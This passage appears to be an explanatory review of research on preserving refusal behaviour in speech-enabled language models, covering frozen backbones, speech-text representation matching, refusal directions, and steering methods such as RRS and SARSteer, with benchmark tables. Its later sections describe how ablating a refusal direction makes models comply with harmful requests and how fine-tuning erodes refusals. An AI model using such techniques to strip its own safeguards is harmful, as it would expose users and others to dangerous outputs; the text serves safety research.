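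A trained prompt can also change a frozen model's behaviour. *Sysformer* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be in text models, using a trained module that adapts the system prompt while the language model stays frozen. Across several models, the module produced an average refusal rate of 88% on harmful requests and kept over-refusal at or below 17%. It made two models with little safety training refuse harmful requests more often. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which already refused most harmful requests, it reduced over-refusal by up to 90%.

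These experiments involved no speech, and the module was trained specifically to improve refusals. A prompt trained only to get spoken questions answered could weaken them instead. A developer who doesn't want to change the backbone could also use the same mechanism to strengthen refusals, by including harmful spoken requests and written refusals in the prompt's training data.

### When the voice departs from the text

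The audio branch can turn a correct written reply into incorrect speech. Hu and colleagues produced an extreme case by letting PRIME-Speech's own audio accumulate across turns along with the text. Normally, the model keeps the text of the conversation but clears its earlier audio at the start of each turn. The table shows the accuracy of the spoken answers, followed by their word error rate.

| Turn | Audio cleared each turn | Audio kept |
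|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.86%, 2.44% | 92.86%, 2.77% |
| 2 | 82.14%, 1.94% | 78.57%, 5.62% |
| 3 | 71.43%, 1.97% | 39.29%, 65.57% |
| 4 | 85.71%, 3.65% | 10.71%, 129.63% |
| 5 and later | 73.13%, 1.48% | 0%, 143.27% |

A word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The backbone and its memory of the text were the same in both versions, so the collapse came from the audio branch. A model in this condition could write a refusal while the user heard something unrelated. A safety test of single questions would not have revealed the problem, which became severe only in the third turn.

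The branch is much more reliable with the audio cleared. Hu and colleagues transcribed its spoken answers with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and compared the transcripts with PRIME-Speech's own text. The word error rate was about 3.3% in both the spoken question answering and multi-turn tests.

Word error rate doesn't measure whether the text was safe. If a model complies with every harmful request, such as by writing accurate burglary instructions, and reads its answers aloud perfectly, its word error rate is 0% and its harmful compliance rate is 100%.

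A low rate on ordinary questions may not hold for refusals either. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, which should make them easy to speak, but the speech branch may have been trained on few of them.

### The comparison with an updated backbone

Hu and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes part of a system to find out what that part contributes. They trained two versions on the same data, updating the backbone in both with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged but combines their output with that of small trainable matrices, which changes how the model behaves.

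All the questions below were spoken. Each cell gives the score for written answers, then the score for spoken ones.

| Version | LLaMA-QA | TriviaQA | BigBench-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME-Speech, frozen backbone | 79.00 / 74.42 | 46.98 / 44.54 | 66.20 / 63.38 |
| LoRA + ESI | 70.00 / 66.33 | 45.81 / 43.76 | 53.75 / 53.25 |
| LoRA + Post LM | 70.33 / 67.00 | 45.32 / 42.79 | 52.96 / 52.36 |

On BigBench-Audio, a test of reasoning, the versions with an updated backbone scored about 13 points lower in writing. They lost about 9 points on LLaMA-QA but less than 2 on TriviaQA. A developer who checked only TriviaQA would have thought the update was almost harmless.

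The three versions also generate audio differently, so the ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of freezing. This matters less for written answers, because we can also compare them with the original speech-to-text model's. That model scored 66.5 on BigBench-Audio, almost the same as PRIME-Speech, so the two LoRA versions have clearly lost ability that the original had.

Training the backbone and the speech parts together may make the voice follow the text more closely. On BigBench-Audio, the LoRA versions scored only about half a point lower in speech than in writing, while PRIME-Speech scored nearly 3 points lower. PRIME-Speech's spoken answers were still better overall because its written answers were much better.

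All of these scores measure ability, and Hu and colleagues report no test of refusals or over-refusal for any version. The only reason to expect PRIME-Speech to keep its written refusals is therefore its design, and nobody has yet published a measurement that would confirm that it does.

### Speech safety in Phi-4-Multimodal

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) includes safety tests for a closely related model, Phi-4-Multimodal, which takes speech, text and images as input and answers in text. Phi-4-Multimodal has 5.6 billion parameters, whereas Hu and colleagues describe their Phi-4-MM as a 7-billion-parameter model. The two may be different versions, so the test results may not apply to PRIME-Speech.

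Microsoft says it kept the text backbone, Phi-4-Mini, entirely frozen. It also trained LoRA matrices with 460 million parameters for speech and applied them to all the backbone's attention and feed-forward layers. The model can leave these matrices out for typed requests, but spoken requests go through them, so the guarantee described above doesn't extend to speech. Anyone relying on a claim that a backbone is frozen should check whether the developer added trainable parts inside it.

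Microsoft also gave Phi-4-Multimodal safety training in speech, using recordings synthesised from its text safety data. In automated tests, 3.25% of the model's written responses to spoken prompts contained harmful content, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. With typed prompts, Phi-4-Multimodal's rate was 4%. These results are encouraging for the combination of frozen weights and spoken safety training, but Microsoft didn't test a version without the spoken safety data, so the results don't show how much the frozen weights contributed. The tests also counted harmful content without measuring how often the model refused.

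The training data contained no sounds other than voices and no jailbreaks designed for audio. Microsoft's red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, found Phi-4-Multimodal more vulnerable to persuasion and to manipulation of the context. The weakness to persuasion was mostly in French and Italian.

Testers also asked Phi-4-Multimodal aloud to infer personal attributes, such as religion, medical conditions or country of origin, from the speaker's voice. It did so for 27% of the prompts, compared with 49% for Qwen2-Audio. Adding a system prompt lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4%. Safety training on typed requests includes no voices, so a frozen backbone has not learned from it to avoid such inferences.

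Microsoft tested Phi-4-Mini and Phi-4-Multimodal on typed questions from XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Phi-4-Mini declined 20.8% of the harmless questions and Phi-4-Multimodal declined 26.4%. If both models used the same text weights, these rates should have been nearly equal. Phi-4-Multimodal also produced harmful content more often in all seven non-English languages tested. Microsoft doesn't explain the differences, which could come from different versions of the weights or from test conditions. Comparing the two models' typed answers question by question would be a good first step toward finding the cause. Microsoft doesn't report how often Phi-4-Multimodal declined harmless spoken requests.

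### Speech safety in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) explains that Meta froze the language model when adding speech to Llama 3 because training it for speech could have interfered with its other tasks. Meta first trained a 1-billion-parameter speech encoder on unlabelled recordings, then trained it together with a projector of about 100 million parameters, which the paper calls an adapter. The resulting model answers in text, and separate speech synthesis components can read the answers aloud.

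Their safety test used MuTox, a set of recordings in 21 languages with labels for toxic speech. They measured how often a model's written output was toxic when the input was not. In English, this happened in 0.84% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.68% with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results provide little evidence about refusals, because a toxicity classifier is designed to detect abusive language, and polite instructions for breaking into a house may contain none. Grattafiori and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmful spoken requests or wrongly refused harmless ones. They also described the speech models as not yet ready for release, so outside testers could not measure this at the time.

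### What a frozen model cannot learn

Freezing a text model prevents its weights from adapting to spoken conversation. The model was trained mostly on text in which one person finishes before the other begins. Moshi learned to handle overlapping speech through training that changed its text model's weights, which freezing rules out.

Freeze-Omni adds components that let the user interrupt while it is talking. The turn-taking classifier reads the backbone's final layer after each short chunk of the user's speech and predicts whether the model should keep listening, start a new reply, or stop listening without replying. The system also runs several copies of the model, and any idle copy can process the next chunk of speech. The backbone itself still takes turns, though. It has not learned to murmur agreement while the user speaks, or to adjust a sentence in response to something it hears halfway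 through. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that Freeze-Omni takes about 1.2 seconds on average to answer, including network delay.

The style of the answers is also hard to change. A text chatbot may write numbered lists or long explanations that are tiring to listen to. A system prompt can ask for shorter answers, but for a lasting change Wang, Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the language model on text in the desired style. The model is then no longer frozen, so the developer loses the guarantee that came from freezing it.

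Freezing the text model also leaves more work for the speech parts. PRIME-Speech adds an audio branch of about 2 billion parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model. When the branch produced one token at a time, it needed 1.09 seconds of computing on an Nvidia H100 processor for each second of speech, which is too slow for live conversation. Producing four tokens at a time reduced this to 0.30 seconds and cut the delay before the first sound from 1.07 to 0.39 seconds. Accuracy stayed about the same, but on FLEURS, a translation test, the word error rate rose from 1.45% to 2.19%.

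The main safety drawback of freezing the backbone is that it cannot learn new refusals by changing its weights. Training the encoder and projector can help only with spoken requests that the backbone already refuses when typed. For the rest, the developer needs a different backbone, a safety prompt or further safety training.

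## Training speech to produce the same internal states as text

Freezing the backbone preserves its refusals of typed requests, but a spoken request enters the backbone as different vectors than its transcript would. Developers can try to remove that difference by training the speech components until a spoken question produces nearly the same representations inside the backbone as its transcript does. If the backbone refuses the typed question, it should then refuse the spoken one. This training requires no harmful recordings or example refusals, so audiobooks paired with their text would be enough.

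### From a recording to a loss

The developer runs the recording of the burglary question through the encoder, projector and backbone, and runs the transcript through the backbone alone. At a chosen layer, the backbone holds one vector for each step of the recording and one for each token of the transcript, so the two sets differ in size. The developer averages each set over time (mean pooling) to get one vector per version, scales both vectors to length 1, and computes a loss that grows as their directions diverge. Training changes only the speech modules, so the transcript's vector is a fixed target.

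Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, use a contrastive loss, which compares each recording with every transcript in the same training batch:

L_align = −Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢ·tⱼ / τ) ]

Here sᵢ is the pooled vector for recording i, tᵢ is the vector for its transcript, and tⱼ ranges over the vectors for all transcripts in the batch. Because the vectors have length 1, their dot product is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. Ye and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.1 and add it to the usual next-token prediction loss.

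Suppose each pooled vector has two numbers instead of the 2,560 in the study's smaller backbone. The spoken burglary question gives (3, 4) and its transcript gives (4, 3). Dividing both by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The only other transcript in the batch is a question about changing a door lock, with the vector (0, 1). Its similarity to the recording is 0.80, and the loss for the recording is about 0.10. If the recording's vector had been (0, 1), the same as the lock question's, the loss would have been about 5.7, and training would have pushed it hard toward the burglary transcript's vector.

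The loss depends on what else is in the batch. If the other transcript had been on an unrelated subject, with the vector (0, −1), a recording at (0, 1) would have had a loss of practically zero, even though its similarity to its own transcript is only 0.60. A developer who wants spoken burglary questions to be clearly separated from spoken lock questions should therefore probably put both kinds in the same batch. A simpler loss, 1 minus the cosine similarity, does not depend on the rest of the batch. It would be 0.04 for the recording at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.40 for the one at (0, 1).

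### Frame rate and layer in a frozen model

In their June 2026 study, Ye and colleagues used this loss in a speech-to-speech model built on Qwen3-4B. The model answers in audio tokens without writing a text answer first. They froze Qwen3-4B and the Whisper speech encoder and trained about 100 million parameters, mostly in the projector and the head that predicts audio tokens. They trained the model first to recognise speech, then to read text aloud, and then to answer spoken questions, using about 2,500 hours of English in total.

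The researchers first varied how many vectors represent each second of speech. In their audiobook data, each second of speech corresponds to an average of 3.32 text tokens, while the encoder produces 50 vectors. The 5.4-second burglary question therefore takes up 270 positions as speech and about 18 as text. They tried eight rates from 50 down to 2.08 vectors per second, putting more information into each vector as the rate fell to keep the total at 600 bits per second. Scores on spoken questions differed by up to a factor of four and peaked at 4.17 and 6.25 vectors per second.

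At 50 tokens per second, the model recognised and produced speech well but answered questions poorly. At the lowest rates, each token held too much speech for the audio head to predict reliably. To find out why the best rate was slightly higher than the text rate, Ye and colleagues stretched and compressed typed questions inside Qwen3-4B. Its MMLU score stayed above 50% at 0.8 to 2.2 times the normal length and dropped sharply below 0.8. If the speech rate only matched the text average, many fast talkers would fall below that limit.

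They then kept the rate at 4.17 and changed the layer at which the loss compares speech with text:

| Where the loss compares speech with text | Score on LLaMA-Questions |
|---|---|
| No matching loss | 23.3 |
| Input embeddings | 21.7 |
| A quarter of the way through the backbone | 25.0 |
| Halfway | 30.7 |
| Three quarters of the way | 27.7 |

These scores come from one question set, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The larger gain at the middle layer suggests that matching speech to text at the backbone's input is not enough. Ye and colleagues think most of the mismatch develops after several layers of processing.

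The model still got more than two thirds of the questions wrong. GPT-4o graded text recovered from the audio tokens, so the scores measure the content of the answers but not the clarity of the speech. A version built on Qwen3-8B reached 39.3, and Moshi scored 21.0. The smaller model also beat Moshi on TriviaQA but not on Web Questions, where it scored 7.9 to Moshi's 9.2, although the paper reports a win on all three. With accuracy this low, a low harmful compliance rate would be weak evidence that the model refuses harmful requests.

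The training data was clean English speech, and both backbones came from the Qwen3 family, so the best rate and layer may differ for other speech or other model families.

### SALAD: forgetting and misalignment

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, divide the loss of ability into two parts. They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

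Forgetting = Σ KL(backbone's prediction from text ‖ speech model's prediction from text)

Misalignment = Σ KL(speech model's prediction from text ‖ speech model's prediction from speech)

Each prediction is the set of probabilities for the next text token. The two quantities correspond to the two differences in the three-way safety test, one caused by changed weights and the other by the speech route. But they measure differences on ordinary text, not specifically on refusals.

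Cuervo and colleagues trained a series of 3-billion-parameter models to see how well misalignment and forgetting predict ability. Misalignment accounted for about 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken questions, and forgetting for about 74% of the variation on typed ones. Ordinary next-token training on speech corpora made misalignment worse the longer it continued, while training the model to copy the backbone's predictions reduced it.

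Their method, SALAD, builds on that second kind of training. It matches outputs instead of internal states and updates the backbone as well as the projector. In the first stage, the model processes passages that switch between speech and text and learns to predict the same next token as the original backbone predicts from text alone. The recordings come from 141,612 hours of audiobooks and conversations, and a third of the batches are plain text to limit forgetting.

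The second stage deals with subjects that people seldom discuss in those recordings. Cuervo and colleagues sorted a large collection of web text into 128 topics, measured misalignment on each, and synthesised extra speech mainly for those where it was highest. This speech, equal to only 1% of the original recordings, raised the smaller model's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 65.5% to 76.7%. The same amount of speech on randomly chosen topics raised it to 71.9%.

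The table gives averages over six multiple-choice tests. The last two columns show how many points each model lost compared with its own text backbone on typed questions, and a negative number means the model did better.

| Model | Accuracy, spoken questions | Loss, spoken | Loss, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-3B | 72.0% | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| SALAD-7B | 75.4% | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
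| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4% | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Cascade with Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 2.2 | none |

SALAD nearly eliminated forgetting on these tests, but misalignment remained, and the cascade still did better on spoken questions. SALAD is a speech-to-text model, and Cuervo and colleagues left speech output to future work. They scored every model by the probability it gave to each written answer.

Measuring the mismatch between speech and text by topic could be useful for safety. Audiobooks and interviews probably contain few requests for help with fraud or weapons, so a model's internal states for speech and text may differ greatly on those subjects even if they match well on average. A developer could measure the mismatch separately on a set of harmful requests.

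### Similar states can still lead to different answers

Research on other models supports the idea that closer representations go with smaller losses. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that the similarity of pooled speech and text vectors has a strong linear relationship with the difference in performance, particularly in models fine-tuned with LoRA. This correlation doesn't show that raising the similarity will fix a given model.

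Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that similar internal states for speech and text did not always lead to equal performance. They compared these states layer by layer for spoken and typed versions of the same questions and scored the models' written answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the states were similar in the middle layers, but the later layers favoured the correct answer by different margins for speech and text. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% with typed questions and 59.9% with spoken ones. The loss varied widely by problem type. In a separate run on four of the types, the model scored 58.0% on navigation problems in both forms, but on puzzles about who is lying it scored 89.6% with typed questions and 52.0% with spoken ones.

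If every vector at some layer were identical for speech and text, a frozen backbone would have to give the same answer, because its later layers would receive the same input. Matching only the averages guarantees much less, because a single word can make a long request harmful while contributing little to its average. Crude matching can also reduce accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors at the input layer to have the same mean and spread as text, the model's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

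One response is to match more layers. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correct answers, for answers that mean the same as its text answers, and for similarity between its speech and text states, averaged over all layers. This method raised Phi-4-MM's accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions from 63.23% to 79.80%, just above the 79.44% that its backbone scored on typed ones. However, it changes the backbone through LoRA, so the developer loses the protection of freezing. In the paper's own results, AlignChat, which keeps its backbone frozen, recovered 99.83% of the backbone's typed accuracy, compared with 98.89% for the paper's method on Qwen2.5-Omni. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that a frozen backbone allows only superficial alignment. All these results are for written answers to knowledge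 and reasoning questions, and results for refusals could differ.

### Whether refusals follow is untested

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Cuervo and colleagues tested refusals or over-refusal. Cuervo and colleagues started from base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not had chat training, so they would have had little to measure. The claim that better understanding of speech improves safety is therefore an inference.

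The closest direct evidence comes from models that take images as input and answer in text. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave models toxic images, such as pornography or weapons, and asked them to describe the toxic content. The text model Mistral-7B, which received written captions instead of images, avoided a toxic answer for 12% to 52% of the captions, depending on the category. LLaVA-1.6, an image model built on Mistral-7B, did so for less than 2% of the images.

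Xu and colleagues traced the failure to the layers where the backbone normally attends strongly to the toxic words in a request and becomes more likely to apologise. In those layers, the vectors for an image differed considerably from those for its caption. The models avoided toxic answers more often when the researchers added the caption's average vector to the image's vectors, especially in the layers that trigger refusals.

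They then trained a new model on Mistral-7B with a loss that pulls each image's pooled vectors toward those of its caption at every layer. Without any safety training on images, the model avoided toxic answers for 9% to 31% of them, about half to three quarters of the backbone's rate on captions. It scored about as well as similar models on general image tasks. The experiment supports the inference, but other parts of the setup may have contributed to the result, since the researchers updated the backbone during part of the training and the model also read a related caption retrieved for each image. Without that caption, it still did better than an ordinary image model. Speech may be an easier case, since a transcript contains exactly the words spoken and a caption only approximates a picture.

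A direct test for speech would take few resources. A researcher could take a backbone that reliably refuses typed harmful requests and train two speech versions on the same data, using the matching loss in only one. Ye and colleagues already trained such a pair for their layer comparison. The researcher would then give both versions the same harmful requests, typed and spoken, along with harmless requests that sound similar. If the inference is right, the version trained with the matching loss should refuse more of the spoken requests that the backbone refuses when typed, without refusing more of the harmless ones.

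The comparison should be made request by request, because a model may respond less safely to either speech or text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that a Phi-4 model tended to give more toxic answers to audio prompts, while a Qwen2 model tended to give more toxic answers to text prompts. It would also help to record how similar the speech and text vectors are for each harmful request. If the requests with the least similar vectors are the ones that the model stops refusing, making the vectors more similar is probably the right fix.

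### The text model sets the limit

Aligning speech more closely with text also carries the text model's weaknesses into speech, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse*. This method should therefore raise the refusal rate for spoken requests toward the backbone's rate for typed ones, but not above it. If the backbone declines 60% of a set of harmful requests in text, the speech model will still answer or deflect the other 40%, even with perfect matching.

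Chen and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence between the internal states produced by speech and by text is at most δ, the probability of any given kind of answer differs by at most √(δ/2). With δ = 0.02, the spoken refusal rate must be within 10 percentage points of the typed one. This result applies only if δ limits the divergence between the full states that determine the answer, on the kind of requests in question. A high cosine similarity between pooled vectors from audiobooks doesn't show that this condition holds.

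Because of this limit, a team should test the backbone in text and repair its safety training before matching speech to it. If the team retrains the backbone afterwards, its internal states will change, and the team will need to repeat the matching because the speech parts were trained to match the old states.

Matching also can't teach a model to respond to risks that the transcript doesn't contain. In one test case from Wang and colleagues' VoxSafeBench, a person with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. The typed question is harmless, so a text model answers it, and a speech model that matched the text model perfectly would answer it too. Matching may even remove useful information about the voice. On questions where tone, stress or background sound can matter, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the audio than with text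 alone, though part of that gap came from how it formatted its answers. A team whose assistant has to notice an impaired driver or a child will need separate training for that, and should check after matching that the model can still detect those cues in the voice.

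## Shifting harmful speech toward the text model's refusal

Matching speech to text treats all requests the same way, harmful or harmless. A developer who mainly wants to recover lost refusals can target just the difference between the internal states that lead to a refusal and those that lead to an answer. This difference appears to be fairly simple in text models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one vector from the internal states of chat models made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

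### A refusal direction in two dimensions

Researchers find this vector by averaging the states of refused inputs and subtracting the average state of answered inputs. Suppose the backbone's state at some layer had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two refused requests produce (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average to (4, 5). Two answered requests produce (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8).

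The dot product of a state with this direction gives the state's position along it. The refused average lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the answered average at 1.4. If the model refuses anything beyond the midpoint, 3.9, it answers the spoken burglary question, whose state (3, 1) lies at 2.6.

Adding 0.3 times the difference, which is called steering, moves the burglary question to 4.1, and the model refuses. The same push moves a harmless question about changing a door lock from 2.0 to 3.5, so the model still answers it. Doubling the push would move the lock question to 5.0 and cause an over-refusal. Removing the direction (ablating it) puts every state at 0, so the model answers everything.

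*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks beyond the model's ability, and finds that they have different directions, but that steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes research in which jailbroken models still represented a request as harmful after they had stopped refusing it. The same was true of the audio models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data.

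### Refusals of speech depend on the language layers

A refusal of a spoken request could depend on the new audio parts or on the text model behind them. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this by removing the refusal direction at one place at a time. They paired each of 588 harmful requests, in 14 categories, with a harmless request on the same subject, and a synthetic voice read all of them aloud. For example, they paired a request for malware with one about how incident responders contain malware.

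The refusal margin compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the model's first written token is a refusal opening such as "I'm" or "Sorry" with the probability that it is a compliant one such as "Sure" or "Here". Qwen2.5-Omni started with an average margin of 6.85 on harmful requests, which corresponds to refusal openings being about 900 times as likely as compliant ones. The table shows how the margin changed on four harm categories that the researchers had not used to calculate the direction.

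| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector output | −0.013 |
| Language layer 8 (of 28) | −0.10 |
| Language layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Language layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Language layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Language layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removal at layer 16 eliminated the margin, while removal at the projector barely changed it. The other four models, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, also depended most on middle or late language layers. The audio parts still matter, because the model can refuse only what reaches its language layers. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the margin fell by 4.7. They tested only certain directions at the projector, so they may have missed a more complicated safety signal there.

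They also calculated a direction from typed requests, using the backbone alone. Removing this text direction while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. This is good evidence that the model refuses speech largely through what it learned from text. However, the recordings were word-for-word readings by synthetic voices, so the model may have been working from something like an internal transcript.

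The size of the effect is less certain than its location. Only the harmless requests came from templates, so the direction partly reflects phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, although layer 8 still had almost no effect. The experiment also doesn't show where a refusal first forms. Harmful and harmless requests were already almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8, and removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Earlier layers may therefore contribute to a refusal that later layers can restore if only one layer is disturbed.

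A lower margin didn't always produce a harmful answer. The margins fell by similar amounts, but removal turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral, 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA2.5. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 began with larger margins, which may have protected them. Foo and Lee left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. A developer with a model like that has few refusals from which to calculate a direction and needs another way to produce them.

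### RRS trains harmful speech to start a refusal

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced RRS, a method to directly elicit the missing refusals, in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. They had earlier measured the safety losses in Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, and they designed RRS to repair them. RRS acts on the backbone's final state just before the reply begins. The model uses that state to score every possible first token, and Qwen models usually begin a refusal with "I".

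1. The researchers took 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset, and had GPT-4-Turbo change one to three words in each to make it harmless. A question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. A synthesiser then read all 1,400 questions aloud.
2. They ran the harmless questions normally. They ran the harmful ones with a written note telling the model to refuse. With the note, Qwen-Audio began every reply with "I", but Qwen2.5-Omni did so only 50.14% of the time.
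3. They subtracted the average harmless state from the average state with the note, and kept only the numbers in the difference that most raise the score for "I".
4. They trained the model so that a harmful question without the note leads to its original state plus this vector, and a harmless question to its original state minus the vector.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the score for "I" is twice the first number minus the second. The difference (3, 4) raises the score by 6 through its first number and lowers it by 4 through its second, so step 3 keeps (3, 0). The burglary question at (3, 1) gets the target (6, 1), and the lock question at (2, 1) gets (−1, 1). Training then minimises this loss:

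L = Σ ‖state − target‖² + ‖new weights − original weights‖²

The second term discourages large changes to the weights. Without it, Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal rate after training was 9.14% instead of 2.06%. Yang and colleagues froze the audio encoder and trained LoRA matrices in the backbone, which took about 35 minutes on two Nvidia A100 processors. The table shows results before and after training, all for written replies. Air-Bench tests general audio abilities, and the scores here come from its speech chat questions.

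| Measure | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, spoken question with written instruction | 56.65% → 7.54% | 28.11% → 5.94% | 10.0% → 2.06% |
| Harmful compliance, typed question | 19.49% → 0.46% | 10.93% → 2.80% | 13.09% → 2.69% |
| Harmful compliance, speech only | not supported | 6.17% → 2.40% | 8.63% → 1.66% |
| Over-refusal | 1.14% → 2.51% | 1.31% → 2.06% | 1.66% → 2.17% |
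| Air-Bench, out of 10 | 6.03 → 5.43 | 6.86 → 6.83 | 5.59 → 5.53 |

The two newer models became much safer with little measured loss of performance. Qwen-Audio, which needed the most repair, lost 0.6 points in chat quality, and its word error rate in speech recognition rose from 8.96% to 10.72%. Qwen2-Audio initially complied far more often when a written instruction accompanied the spoken question (28.11%) than when the input was speech alone (6.17%), so much of the weakness that the team found in 2024 probably came from combining text with speech.

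A simpler method trained the models on the same 1,400 questions, but taught them only to begin with "I" or with an ordinary opening. It reduced harmful compliance about as well, but over-refusal rose to between 6% and 10%. When the researchers replaced the reworded harmless questions with unrelated ones, over-refusal rose to between 8% and 18%. Any method of training refusals would benefit from including harmless questions that closely resemble the harmful ones.

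Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did worst. Training Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,400 spoken questions, some harmful and some harmless, each paired with a complete safe answer, raised its harmful compliance on spoken questions from 10.0% to 34.0%.

RRS also worked when the written instructions became part of the recordings, which is closer to how people use a voice assistant. In that version, Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful compliance fell from 8.63% to 1.60%, and its VoiceBench score fell from 73.42 to 72.24. However, all the models came from the Qwen family, and the tests used harmful questions without jailbreaks. RRS also changes the backbone, so it can't be combined with the guarantee that freezing it provides.

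### SARSteer adds a refusal vector while the model runs

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal states as it answers, without changing its weights. The researchers start with 100 spoken harmful questions, each paired with a written request for detailed steps. The model processes every question twice, the second time with "I cannot assist with that." added to the written request. Because the recording is the same both times, the average difference between the two sets of states, v, reflects the added refusal. The researchers calculate v at every layer.

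Adding v to every request could also make the model refuse harmless ones. To limit this, Lin and colleagues run 100 harmless versions of the questions, such as how to obtain an official bank statement instead of a fake one. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to identify the ten main directions in the harmless states. They then subtract the part of v that lies along those directions:

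v_used = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the ten directions. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless states (0, 1) and (2, 1) differ only in their first number, so a refusal vector of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). While the model generates its reply, SARSteer adds 0.1 times the remaining vector to the state at each layer.

The method adds the same vector to every state, so it is not obvious why it should spare harmless requests. If refusal depended only on the position along one fixed line, harmful and harmless requests would move equally far toward refusal, and removing part of the vector would only change how far they move. Lin and colleagues argue that the later layers respond to the added vector differently for harmful and harmless requests. They show that the vector is somewhat better aligned with harmful states than with harmless ones, but this doesn't measure how the later layers respond.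 Their better evidence is an experiment with the full vector v, which reduced harmful compliance about as much as the corrected vector but had a worse balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

They measure that balance with the balanced refusal rate, the average of the refusal rate on harmful questions and the share of harmless questions not refused. A model that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that refuses nothing. These are the results for written replies to 250 harmful spoken questions and their 250 harmless partners:

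| Model | Harmful compliance | Balanced refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 70.2% → 79.95% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% → 31.2% | 71.8% → 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% → 5.2% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% → 30.0% | 71.4% → 69.2% |

Most of the large gain is on Qwen2-Audio, a model from 2024. Qwen3-Omni improved by five questions out of 250, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

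SARSteer had little effect on helpfulness. With it, the three models in the lower rows refused at most 1.6% of the harmless questions. AdaShield, a written safety prompt, cut harmful compliance further on all three but made them refuse about 55% of the harmless questions. On Air-Bench, SARSteer changed Qwen2-Audio's average score from 7.43 to 7.53 and Kimi-Audio's from 7.20 to 7.10. The refusal counts are rough, however, because Lin and colleagues searched for phrases such as "avoid" and "It's important to note", which also occur in helpful answers.

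Their judge for harmful answers was strict. Human annotators reviewed 500 replies and considered 43 of the 226 it had marked unsafe to be safe. Most of these errors would inflate the reported rate of harmful compliance. The judge's strictness may also help explain why Qwen2.5-Omni started at 42.0% here but at 10.0% in the RRS tests, even though both teams drew their questions from the same source and asked for detailed steps. The size of the improvement is therefore not comparable between the two papers.

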